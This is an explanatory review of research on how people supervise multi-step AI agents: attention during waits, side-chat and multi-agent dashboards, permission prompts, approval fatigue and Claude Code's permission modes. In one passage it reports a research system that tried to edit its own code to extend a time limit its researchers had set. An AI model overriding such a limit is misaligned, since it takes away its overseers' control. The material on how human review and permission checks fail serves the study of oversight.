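# How delegating multi-step tasks to AI agents affects attention, control, trust and the meaning of work

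## What a person hands over to an agent

An AI agent is a system built on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. It takes a goal, plans steps, carries them out with software tools and revises its plan as results come in. People use agents to write and test software, fill in forms, search the web, analyse data and book travel. OpenAI added an "agent mode" to ChatGPT in 2025, and other companies sell similar products. Researchers in human-computer interaction have since begun to study what people do while an agent works, how well they check it, how far they trust it, and whether they regard the result as their own. Much of this research builds on older studies of aircraft autopilots and automated industrial plants, where people had already gone from doing a job to watching a machine do it.

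### The working cycle

The user starts a run by stating a goal in ordinary language. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe an agent as a language model joined to an "action layer", software that can reach a browser, files, databases or other services. The model only produces text. The action layer executes some of that text as commands and returns the results to the model as more text, such as the contents of a web page or an error message. The model then produces the next command, or a new plan if the old one has failed. This repeats until the model's output marks the goal as reached or includes a question for the user, or the agent stops without finishing.

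Magentic-UI, a research agent from Microsoft, lets the user follow the cycle. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a run from the user's side. The user types a task and receives a proposed plan, which they can edit before the agent starts. The agent works through the plan in small browser actions, and the interface prints a line of text for each one and stores screenshots at intervals. The agent stops to ask for approval before any action it cannot undo, and the user can take over the browser at any moment. The run ends with a final answer and a summary of the process.

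A basic chatbot produces one output for each query and leaves any action to the person, though many chatbots now search the web before they reply. Someone who asks about cheap flights reads the reply, decides whether to believe it, and opens the airline's website. A wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it. A script does act, but it follows steps that a programmer fixed beforehand, so anyone who can read it knows what it will do. It will rename ten thousand files the same way every time, and it usually stops with an error when it meets a case the programmer did not foresee.

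### What changes when the agent looks for another way

Suppose a father asks an agent to book four days in Lisbon during the school holidays for two adults and two children, with direct flights, for under 2,000 euros. The agent plans to pick a flight on the airline's own site, find a hotel, and ask before paying. The airline's site blocks automated visitors. The agent tries again, fails, and moves to a travel agency's site, which sells the same flight for slightly more, on a fare that allows no changes. It picks a room with a double bed and a sofa bed, because the request did not mention beds. After 25 minutes, the agent gives the father an itinerary for 1,940 euros and asks whether to pay.

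A script would have stopped at the blocked page, and a chatbot would have listed some airlines. The agent got much further, but it also gave up the family's right to change the flight.

Neither the father nor the company that built the agent could have known that route when he made the request. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that agents are flexible by design, so nobody can list all their possible action sequences and failures in advance. They conclude that testing before release cannot cover everything and that somebody has to judge the agent's conduct while it runs. An obstacle may also be a limit that someone set on purpose. Passi and Singh recount a case from 2024, when the company Sakana AI was testing a system meant to automate scientific research. Some experiments ran past the researchers' time limit, and the system tried to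 edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

When an agent finishes a task, it mostly shows the user the steps that worked. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues name several things that a user may need to review but that a list of completed actions leaves out: information the agent looked for and did not find, sources it never opened, and choices too small to justify an interruption that still shaped the result. In one of their tasks, the agent had to collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe site. In most failed attempts, it had not scrolled to the examples in the appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible on the screen. A user cannot tell from the list alone that such items are missing.

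Every request leaves gaps, and an agent that stopped at each one would be of little use. According to OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, the model fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, the company's coding product, it can keep working on other parts of the task while it waits for a reply. If none comes, it proceeds on "sensible assumptions" where appropriate and waits only on consequential decisions. This policy is reasonable, but it means the user also hands over the judgment of which decisions are consequential. The father might have counted the fare conditions as consequential, or he might not have known until he saw them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed that their participants' idea of a correct result often shifted while they worked with the agent, so even a very careful request would have left gaps.

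Nobody can predict with much confidence how long a run will take, because each obstacle adds an unknown number of steps. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra averages roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with roughly 75 minutes for the previous model. These times are simulated, and an average is little help in predicting any single run. The agent wait, the interval between giving an agent a task and getting a result or a question back, is long enough for a person to start something else. Eight of the twelve participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study said they would like to do that and come back later to review.

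Passi and Singh call what connects these changes "delegated discretion". People have always delegated action to tools, such as an airbag that protects a passenger or a sensor that monitors the air. With an agent, they argue, people also delegate discretion, "the judgment involved in deciding what procedure should be followed". They give an example from science, where they did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. A published paper may report only that the researchers "removed outliers", but to do this the researchers had to decide which measurements counted as errors and how much variation the conclusion could bear. A scientist who gives the analysis to an agent also gives it those decisions.

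People also delegate discretion to other people. A human travel agent would have had to choose a fare too, but has a professional duty to the client and can answer for the choice afterwards. Passi and Singh warn that with an AI agent, the user may stay formally accountable for the outcome while no longer seeing how the decisions were made.

### Older ideas about supervising machines

Engineers and psychologists worked on a similar problem for decades before language models existed. They described *levels of automation*, which can differ from one part of a job to another. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out the best-known version in 2000. They separated four functions that a designer can automate a little or a lot: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. For the last two, they used a ten-point scale that Sheridan had developed in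 the 1970s. Near the middle of the scale, the machine suggests one course of action and carries it out if the human approves. One step up, it acts unless the human objects within a set time. At the top, it acts without regard to the human. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, found that more automation tended to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but also to make people worse at coping when the automation failed.

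In this scheme, a script mostly automates carrying out actions, while a chatbot does some of the gathering and analysing of information. An agent can take on all four functions, and its level of automation varies within a single run. In the Lisbon example, the agent was in the middle of the scale for the payment, where it waited for approval, and near the top for the choice of website, which it never mentioned. OpenAI's rule about unanswered questions is near the level at which silence counts as consent. So "the user is in control" may be true of only some decisions in a run.

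Sheridan calls the person's remaining job *supervisory control*. The person sets a goal, a computer pursues it through its own sensors and motors, and the person checks on it from time to time, steps in when needed and learns for the next round. The idea came from work on remote manipulators. In experiments in the 1960s, Sheridan and William Ferrell found that people operating a mechanical arm over a delayed connection would make a small move, wait to see the result, and then make another. Operators could avoid this waiting by giving the machine short goals to pursue by itself. Handing a task to an AI agent is also supervisory control, although a manipulator's supervisor knew fairly well what the arm could do, and an agent's user may not.

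In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a short paper that is still widely cited. She argued that designers automate tasks because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave those operators to do whatever could not be automated, monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Both duties require skill and an up-to-date picture of the process, which operators used to get from doing the work. If the machine was given the job because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is also poorly placed to judge those decisions. Bainbridge did no experiment for the paper, but based her argument on studies of industrial process operators and on laboratory work showing that people cannot keep close watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens.

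Later research measured parts of this argument. A supervisor is *out of the loop* when they no longer know enough about what an automated system is doing to step in. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with an automated adviser, which then failed. Those who had worked under full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide by themselves. *Complacency* is reduced checking of a system because it has usually been right. In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people doing a simulated flight task missed far more failures of an automated monitor when its reliability had been constant than when it had varied. The effect disappeared when watching the monitor was their only job. This matters for agents because people delegate to them so that they can do something else in the meantime.

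Mitchell and colleagues argue that Bainbridge's irony holds for AI agents, and Passi and Singh expect a highly reliable agent to be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, for the reason given in the complacency research. Both claims are plausible, but they are inferences from experiments that used cockpit displays and control tasks. Overseeing an agent could be easier or harder than those experiments suggest. A pilot has a few seconds to take over, whereas a person who gets a spreadsheet from an agent can spend the afternoon checking it, unless the agent has already emailed it to a client. But a pilot knows what altitude the aircraft should be at, while an agent's user often has no such reference because the agent chose how to do the task.

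### What agents can do in late 2026

The amount of work a person can hand over to an agent has grown a great deal in about a year. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark in October 2025 made up of 240 projects, most of them from freelance marketplaces, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a human professional 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and input files, and it succeeds if human evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's and acceptable to a reasonable client. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, compared with 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

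More than half of the projects still fell below the standard, and the evaluators had a finished professional version to compare them with, which a user would not have. Tests on less tidy work gave similar results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models the regular tasks of their own research group, Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects. The two leading models earned 65% of the marks on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

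Agents seem to be weakest at judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November 2026 by the evaluation group METR, reports that progress remains exponential on some tasks (press coverage is summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Progress is strongest in fields like coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on success and failure. It is slower where success is hard to define. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. If this holds more widely, agents are least dependable in the parts of a task where the user delegates the most discretion.

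People hand over long tasks to agents. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as able to work for days on ambiguous engineering problems and to coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents at the company did six hours of interactive work for every hour an employee worked. It estimates that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Anthropic is an extreme case because it makes agents and has rebuilt its work around them.

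### Five things that can change for the person

Delegation on this scale can affect a person in several ways that are easy to confuse. *Attention* is what the person focuses on while the agent works, and how fully they refocus to check the result. *Control* is the practical ability to steer, correct or stop the agent. The father in the Lisbon example had control over the payment because it needed his approval, but that control was of little use if he was answering email and never read the fare conditions.

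*Trust* is the willingness to rely on the agent, and researchers call it *calibrated trust* when it matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. The *sense of agency* is the experience of causing an outcome through one's own action, which psychologists have measured in a flight simulator while varying how much the automation did. ("Agency" here refers to the person, not the AI agent.) *Meaning* covers whether the work still seems worth doing and still one's own, and whether it uses and builds skills that the person cares about. These do not always go together. A programmer may have calibrated trust in an agent and catch every error it makes but still feel that somebody else wrote the program, while another may feel like the author of code that nobody has properly read.

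## Attention while the agent works

When the father asked for a trip to Lisbon, he did not know the request would take 25 minutes. Jakob Nielsen's 1993 guidelines for interface designers cover much shorter delays. They state that a person's train of thought is interrupted after about one second, and that their attention wanders after about ten. Long waits cause little trouble if people expect them. A "deep research" tool, which compiles a report from many web pages, tells users they can leave and notifies them when it finishes.

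Many waits for an agent are longer than a brief delay but shorter than a long job. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, studied waits of roughly 15 seconds to several minutes, during which the agent may finish, stall or need an answer at any moment. The median wait in their experiment was a little over a minute. They had a language model predict each wait from the request and the first signs of progress, but the predictions were mostly too long and never accurate enough to use. Some runs last much longer. The Decoder reported, from Anthropic's usage data for its coding agent Claude Code, that the longest one in a thousand runs lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous September.

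### Watching or leaving

Psychologists usually treat an interruption as a sequence in which a person stops one task, does another and then returns to the first. They mainly measure the *resumption lag*, the time it takes to get going again. Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton proposed in 2002 that a suspended goal fades from memory while the person does something else, and that a cue such as a half-written sentence helps to bring it back. Christopher Monk and colleagues found in 2008 that people took longer to resume after longer and more demanding interruptions. Choosing when to be interrupted does not seem to help, since Ioanna Katidioti and colleagues found in 2016 that people lost more time when they interrupted themselves than when something else interrupted them.

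When someone turns away from a working agent to answer email, the agent keeps going, so they have to monitor both. One of Pu and colleagues' participants said, "you're constantly checking — your vigilance is everywhere." Altmann and Trafton's account suggests a further problem, which none of these studies measured. When the person returns, the screen may no longer show the cues that would remind them what they were thinking, because the agent has moved on.

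Pu and colleagues interviewed four software engineers, four designers and four researchers at a large technology company, all of whom used agents daily. They asked each person to describe the last two or three times they had waited for an agent to finish, because people describe recent events more reliably than their habits. Ten of the 12 often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But they usually could not follow the trace of the agent's steps, and watching felt like a waste of time. One participant regularly failed to notice that a run had ended, even while looking straight at it.

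Eleven of the 12 people switched to other work during waits, and seven turned to their phones or social media, which they did not consider time well spent. These numbers overlap, so most people must have watched some runs and left others. Some stayed and tried to plan their next request but had nowhere to write it down. If they opened a second chat to plan in, it had no information about the run in progress, and some started another agent to gather the same information again.

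### A side chat for the wait

Pu and colleagues built a browser extension called Sidecar to make staying in the agent's tab more useful. Their interviewees had been firm that they did not want pop-ups, and one expected to react to them with "don't tell me what to do." Sidecar adds a small chat panel to the tab. A separate language model reads the conversation, the agent's trace and the code or video the agent is producing. The user can ask this model about the run or draft the next request with its help. Under the chat, Sidecar lists decisions the agent has made that the user never specified, such as a formula for how many dishes a party needs, and directions the user might explore, such as tracking guests' allergies. Sidecar cannot change the agent's work, and nothing from it reaches the agent until the user sends it.

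Sixteen people, again from a large technology company, tested Sidecar. Eight made short promotional videos and eight built small web tools. Each person did one task with Sidecar and one without, spending about 15 minutes on each, and the order was balanced across the group. The researchers encouraged them to do whatever they normally did while waiting. The software logged 119 waits, and participants rated both conditions on seven-point scales at the end.

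| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Share of waiting time spent away from the tab | 35% | 13% |
| Attention felt fragmented (median rating) | 6 | 3 |
| Made progress while the agent worked | 2 | 5 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5 |
| Considered alternatives they would not have thought of | 4 | 6 |
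| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5 |

Participants opened 45 of the 112 suggestions that Sidecar displayed. Some of the new ideas came from suggestions that did not match what the participant wanted. One person was making a restaurant advertisement with dogs in it and wanted more of the restaurant, but Sidecar kept suggesting personalities for the dogs. Reading these suggestions reminded the participant to add a closing shot of the restaurant's logo. While the agent was still working, six people noticed a decision they did not want. In the other condition, one of these six had not understood what the agent was building until the finished interface appeared.

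The median rating for mental demand doubled. Participants welcomed some of the extra effort because they were thinking harder about their own task, but they also had to work out what each suggestion meant and how it related to the agent's run. Suggestions that reached several steps ahead were the most tiring, and one person described a loop in which following up on one idea led to the next. One designer wanted to know where the font had come from, but she received questions about an algorithm, which she had been happy to leave to the agent.

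The fall from 35% to 13% is large, but it measures which tab was open. A participant who picked up a phone and left the agent on the screen counted as staying, and at least one did this. Using Sidecar also counted as staying, and many participants said they looked at it more than at the agent's code. The result shows that people stayed closer to the task, but not that they supervised the agent better. The researchers also did not score the finished videos and tools. The comparison condition had no side chat, so the study cannot separate the effect of the suggestions from the effect of having somewhere to write.

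Five participants mentioned the tool's novelty, which may wear off. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which builds agents, and the lead author did the work as an intern there. The test ran on Google's products. Google gains if people use such products while they wait for an agent, although Pu and colleagues report the rise in mental demand prominently.

### Several agents at once

Many programmers fill the wait by starting another agent. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people in their own research organisation at Microsoft who often do this. They usually began running several agents at once because they were waiting for something. One said, "I don't wanna wait sequentially for things to happen." On average, the interviewees estimated that they did 45% of their coding with several agent sessions at once, 49% with a single session and 6% without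 AI. They most commonly ran three sessions at a time.

All 14 people reported burdens from coordinating and monitoring agents. Coordinating means deciding how to divide the work, what each agent needs to know and which job must finish first. Monitoring means noticing when an agent has finished, failed or asked a question. One person could no longer remember, or even find, what they had told the first agent when they returned to it. Another compared the job to being "a quarterback across three sessions" and sometimes missed alerts when absorbed in one of them.

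Long and colleagues grouped the ways people coped into five strategies: Plan, Isolate, Log, Observe and Triage. Before starting any agent, people planned by breaking up a large goal, choosing one main task to follow closely and writing down what each agent would need. To isolate the agents, 11 of the 14 participants divided the work so that no two agents would change the same files. One had found that sorting out overlapping changes took longer than doing the jobs in sequence would have. Seven kept logs in text files to remind themselves of earlier decisions, and could also use them to brief the next agent. To observe the agents, ten arranged their screens so that every session was visible at a glance, but turning away even briefly often meant missing an update.

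With these improvised arrangements, people found it hard to decide which agent needed attention now. They looked for four signals: a finished job, a question, an error and an unexpected delay. Questions and errors needed the quickest response, but people missed them most consistently. An agent could wait a long time for an answer to a question nobody had seen.

ParallelPilot, the tool they built around these strategies, has a planning screen that shows which jobs depend on each other or touch the same file, a log of each session, and a dashboard that flags agents needing attention. Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, tested it on two small programming projects of six jobs each. They had 20 minutes per project and used the tool for one. With ParallelPilot they finished 5.7 jobs on average, compared with 4.2 without it, and completed 63% more jobs per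 minute. At their busiest, they ran about one more agent at once with the tool. On seven-point scales, ratings of the effort of tracking agents fell from 4.6 to 2.8, and ratings for noticing when an agent had finished or needed them rose from 3.6 to 6.2.

Participants' sense of control changed little with ParallelPilot, from 3.9 to 4.3, as did their rating of how well their interventions redirected the agents. Neither change was statistically significant. Nine of the 16 found the output equally easy to verify with or without the tool, four preferred ParallelPilot for this and three preferred working without it. Long and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this is because a dashboard can show that an agent has stopped, but people have to look at a busy agent's work to find out whether it may be solving the wrong problem. Some participants also said that checking each session by hand had helped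 them remember what it was doing. One noticed "a tendency to just keep going forward" with ParallelPilot and asked fewer follow-up questions.

The gain in speed probably depends on how the study was set up. Nobody had to review or merge the code, which takes much of the time in real projects. The researchers checked that each finished job matched a change in the code, which is a light test of quality. Participants also watched a short video about the five strategies before using ParallelPilot but not before the other condition, so some of the improvement may come from the advice. But six of the eight who used the tool first said they applied what they had learned to the second project, which would make the measured difference smaller. Microsoft sells Copilot, the coding agent that participants used.

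### Time spent managing agents

In Anthropic's report on its own workforce, Wilmers and colleagues describe the same pressure across the whole company and call human attention the bottleneck for agent output. Employees respond with *meta-work*, such as building tools to see what agents are doing and monitoring chains of agents. Neely (2026), a governance adviser, reports in *Human oversight wears out the overseer* that the share of agent sessions at Anthropic devoted to meta-work rose from 10% to 22% in six months. Neely takes the figures from Marek Kowalkiewicz's account of the report.

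That is a share of sessions, which may differ a good deal from the share of anyone's working day. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) says the activities include writing specifications for runs with many agents, giving agents performance reviews, and setting up one agent to sort other agents' requests or review their output. Once such an agent is running, it may need little human time. So the rise partly reflects people handing supervision to agents. Infrastructure staff had the highest share of meta-work, at 29%.

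Hochstein notes that, at 250 words a minute, marketing and communications staff would need 12 hours a week to read everything their agents produce, and legal and policy staff would need 26. Engineers and researchers would need 424 hours, more than the 168 in a week. Somebody has to decide which parts to read, and the agents give little help. One engineer complained that an agent that wants its juice box opened sounds just as alarmed as one that has sliced its finger. Hochstein connects this with a paper on automation as a "team player", published more than twenty years ago, in which Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues argued that an automated partner needs some model of what the people around it are doing and intend to do. Without one, an agent cannot judge whether its question is worth an interruption.

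Two publications give different versions of another number from the report. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in sessions come from agents waiting for a person, while *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) says that the agent is idle for 80% of an interactive session. Neely points out that, in either version, a measure based on clock time counts an employee going home for the night as a bottleneck. Hochstein adds that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may still matter to employees. One of Long and colleagues' interviewees described a late reply as "wasting my agent's time", and a person who thinks this way will find it hard to leave an agent alone.

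### Fatigue from supervision

The phrase "AI brain fry" spread through the business press in March 2026. It comes from *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard Business Review article that defines it as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. For the study, Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI, and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies.

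According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark “brain fry,” new research finds* (2026), 14% of AI users said they had experienced "brain fry". Futurism's *Workers Are Cooked* reports that people whose AI use involved a lot of oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue. The article also quotes an engineering manager who kept switching between AI tools and double-checking everything until it felt like having "a dozen browser tabs" open in the head. People who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had lower burnout scores, but not less mental fatigue.

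The survey is better evidence that some people feel this way than that supervising agents causes it. People who said they had "ever" felt it may have felt it only once, and the definition already names AI as the cause, so respondents had to judge what had tired them. The link with oversight is a correlation. Julie Bedard told Axios that the team began the research because they saw the problem in people regarded as high performers, who may have taken on more work of every kind. In its own summary, BCG says only that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion.

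The survey also covered AI tools in general, including ones that never act by themselves. ITPro reports rates of 26% in marketing, 19% in human resources, 18% in software development and about 9% among managers and leaders. Software developers are probably the heaviest users of agents, so we would expect their rate to be the highest if supervising agents were the main cause. Long and colleagues' interviews are more directly relevant, and people in them did describe running several sessions as tiring. But the 14 interviewees had chosen to work that way, and nobody measured their fatigue.

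### Leaving the wait empty

Sidecar and a second agent both fill the time a user spends waiting, but people often rest while they wait. Pu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jian Zheng and Ge Gao in which people spent about 60% of their everyday waiting time on leisure, as well as research suggesting that very short breaks help people stay attentive. One of their interviewees said that "not every window of time needs to be filled with a system." A 2026 commentary in Fortune similarly argues that people who fill every gap in the day with more prompting never feel fully rested.

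Programmers have already lost some of this rest. A developer interviewed by Long and colleagues recalled a well-known comic in which programmers play while their code compiles. With five or six agents running, the developer was now "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". At Anthropic, people who take a break from managing agents typically join a meeting, and the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

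Waiting for an agent with nothing else to do is often not restful. When participants in the Sidecar study worked without the tool, they were free to relax while they waited, but ten of the 16 were not quite happy with how they had spent the time. One, who had looked at messages and shopped online, said such things "add up into stress or noise". This was probably because they had to keep checking on the agent. It is usually harder to guess when an agent will finish than when code will finish compiling, and an agent may need an answer partway through.

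If that is right, an agent that reliably calls the user back and asks its questions all at once would help the user rest more than a better way to fill the wait. Running fewer agents would help too. Neither Pu and colleagues nor Long and colleagues tested this, and their sessions lasted about an hour, too short to show how tired people were by evening. A single 75-second wait hardly matters, but someone who works with agents all day may have dozens of them.

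## Permission requests and the habit of approving

An agent sometimes interrupts the user's wait with a permission request, pausing to ask the user to allow or refuse one action, such as deleting a file. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found such requests in 15 of the 21 deployed agents they examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. Researchers have mostly studied these requests with programmers, whose agents often need permission because they run commands on the user's own computer.

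### From request to click

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test case in which a user asks an agent to delete out-of-date experiment files for a range of work items. The user does not specify whose files to delete. The agent searches for matching files and proposes a command that would delete some belonging to a colleague.

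Before a command runs, the software around the model checks it against a set of rules. In manual mode, Claude Code pauses before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation. The user sees the proposed command and can allow it once, tell the agent not to ask about such commands again, or refuse.

To decide well whether to approve a command that deletes files, the user needs to know which files it will delete, who owns them, whether anyone can restore them, and whether the original request covered them. The command may not show any of this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, links 31 of them to prompts that displayed a command but not its effect. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains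 to run.

Permission requests can arrive seconds apart. Wang and colleagues note that a single instruction to reorganise a program's login code can lead to dozens of prompts. Nearly all of them are harmless, so a user who reads each one carefully spends time and attention but almost never finds a problem. As a result, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Anthropic calls *approval fatigue*. It resembles the complacency that psychologists found in people monitoring reliable automation, except that the person still has to click to approve each request.

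### Claude Code's permission modes

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's 2026 engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic offers several modes that interrupt users less than manual mode. One lets the agent edit files in the project folder, where the user can review the changes afterwards, but still asks before most other commands. Another lets the agent explore and write a plan, but normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. A bypass mode removes almost every prompt and offers no protection. Users can also put the agent in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks its commands can reach. Anthropic considers sandboxing safe but laborious, because the user has to configure each new capability.

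In auto mode, a second language model reviews the riskier actions in place of the user and blocks those it classifies as dangerous or outside the request. The agent then looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Anthropic released a preview in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and began making auto mode the default in August. Many users have therefore stopped working in the way the 93% figure describes.

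Users of OpenAI's products face a similar choice. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five agents from the two companies in May and June 2026. They found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they couldn't inspect and had little control over.

### What an approval rate can show

A 93% approval rate depends on both how carefully people read requests and how many requests deserve refusal, so on its own it doesn't show that people aren't reading. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent makes 1,000 requests and 50 of them (5%) deserve refusal.

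| Reviewer | Bad requests refused (of 50) | Good requests refused (of 950) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 50 | 0 | 95% |
| Catches everything but is overcautious | 50 | 20 | 93% |
| Refuses 7% at random, without reading | about 4 | about 66 | 93% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The perfect reviewer approves a larger share of requests than the average Claude Code user. The overcautious reviewer, who reads every request, has the same approval rate as the random one, who reads none.

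In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports a newer approval rate of 97% and interprets it as a sign that many users approve by reflex. A user who refused 3% of requests could have caught every bad one if 1% deserved refusal, but at most three-fifths of them if 5% did. Anthropic does not report what share deserved refusal. The rise from 93% to 97% also does not show that attention fell, since the agents may have improved.

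The same article reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do not approve everything. But plans are easier to understand than commands and more likely to need changes, so comparing the two does not show how many bad commands users miss.

To find that out, researchers need requests for which they know the right answer. They can then count how many bad requests a person refuses, and how many good ones the person refuses by mistake, and see whether either number changes as the person sees more requests. Anthropic did part of this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5%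 of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 93%, but it probably overstates the problem because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Each person saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Anthropic does not say whether it assigned the timing at random, and people who click quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. The company also used the result to justify a change to its product.

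Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran a similar test with people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, including seven that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action allowed 94% of the necessary actions and about 40% of the seven unrequested ones. Their overall approval rate works out at about 73%, which looks far more vigilant than 93% despite the unrequested actions they allowed. Some of those approvals may have been deliberate. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only seven people let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

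### What developers report

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues reported how software practitioners handle permission requests in their own work. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (people could choose more than one answer). Only 30.8% said they reviewed the agent's changes step by step, while 52.3% checked the result at the end.

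Most people said they adjusted their attention to the risk. About three-quarters looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Some were more careful at work than on personal projects. Familiarity reduced attention, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said that careful review defeated the purpose of a fast tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

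Such habits are sensible if people can tell at a glance which requests are risky. The survey cannot show whether they can, because it relied on self-reports. In it, 70.1% of respondents also said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 13.6%, although the two figures come from different people in different situations.

Developers who check an agent's code carefully do not necessarily check its actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, from reading passwords to running destructive commands. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one of these types without close review. Among everyone else the share was 67%, a difference that chance could explain. Often approving just one type this way was enough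 to be counted, and doing so can be reasonable when the action is familiar and low-risk. But only 20% kept or checked a log of what their agents had done, and an agent can expose a password without leaving any sign of it in the code.

Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve requests without close review than those who had not (70% versus 43%). Heavy users may hear about more problems and also approve more requests, but the gap remained when Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Warning developers about approval fatigue is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

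### Fewer and better requests

Users often write standing rules to reduce the number of requests. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. More experienced users also turn on auto-approve more often.

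Yan found no sign that people judge permission requests better when they see fewer of them, as they should if fatigue is the problem. In one condition, a language model allowed eight harmless actions and passed ten to the user, including all seven that exceeded the task. Those users blocked 54% of the seven, no better than people who were asked about every action. In another condition, users set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18 and blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. Most had chosen "ask me" for nearly every category, and they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. This experiment is not enough to establish that, and some people in the rules group joined later without random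 assignment. Eighteen requests may also be too few to tire anyone.

Software could also learn from past approvals when to stop requesting approval. *Hedwig* (2026) is a system that adjusts how often a coding agent consults its user. In tests, a simulated user approved 95% of requests, and Hedwig inferred a preference for fewer check-ins. It stopped requesting approval for low-risk plans but kept its checks on sensitive files. In the illustration above, the reviewer who makes no mistakes also approves 95% of requests. Salerno and colleagues warn against such inferences because repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

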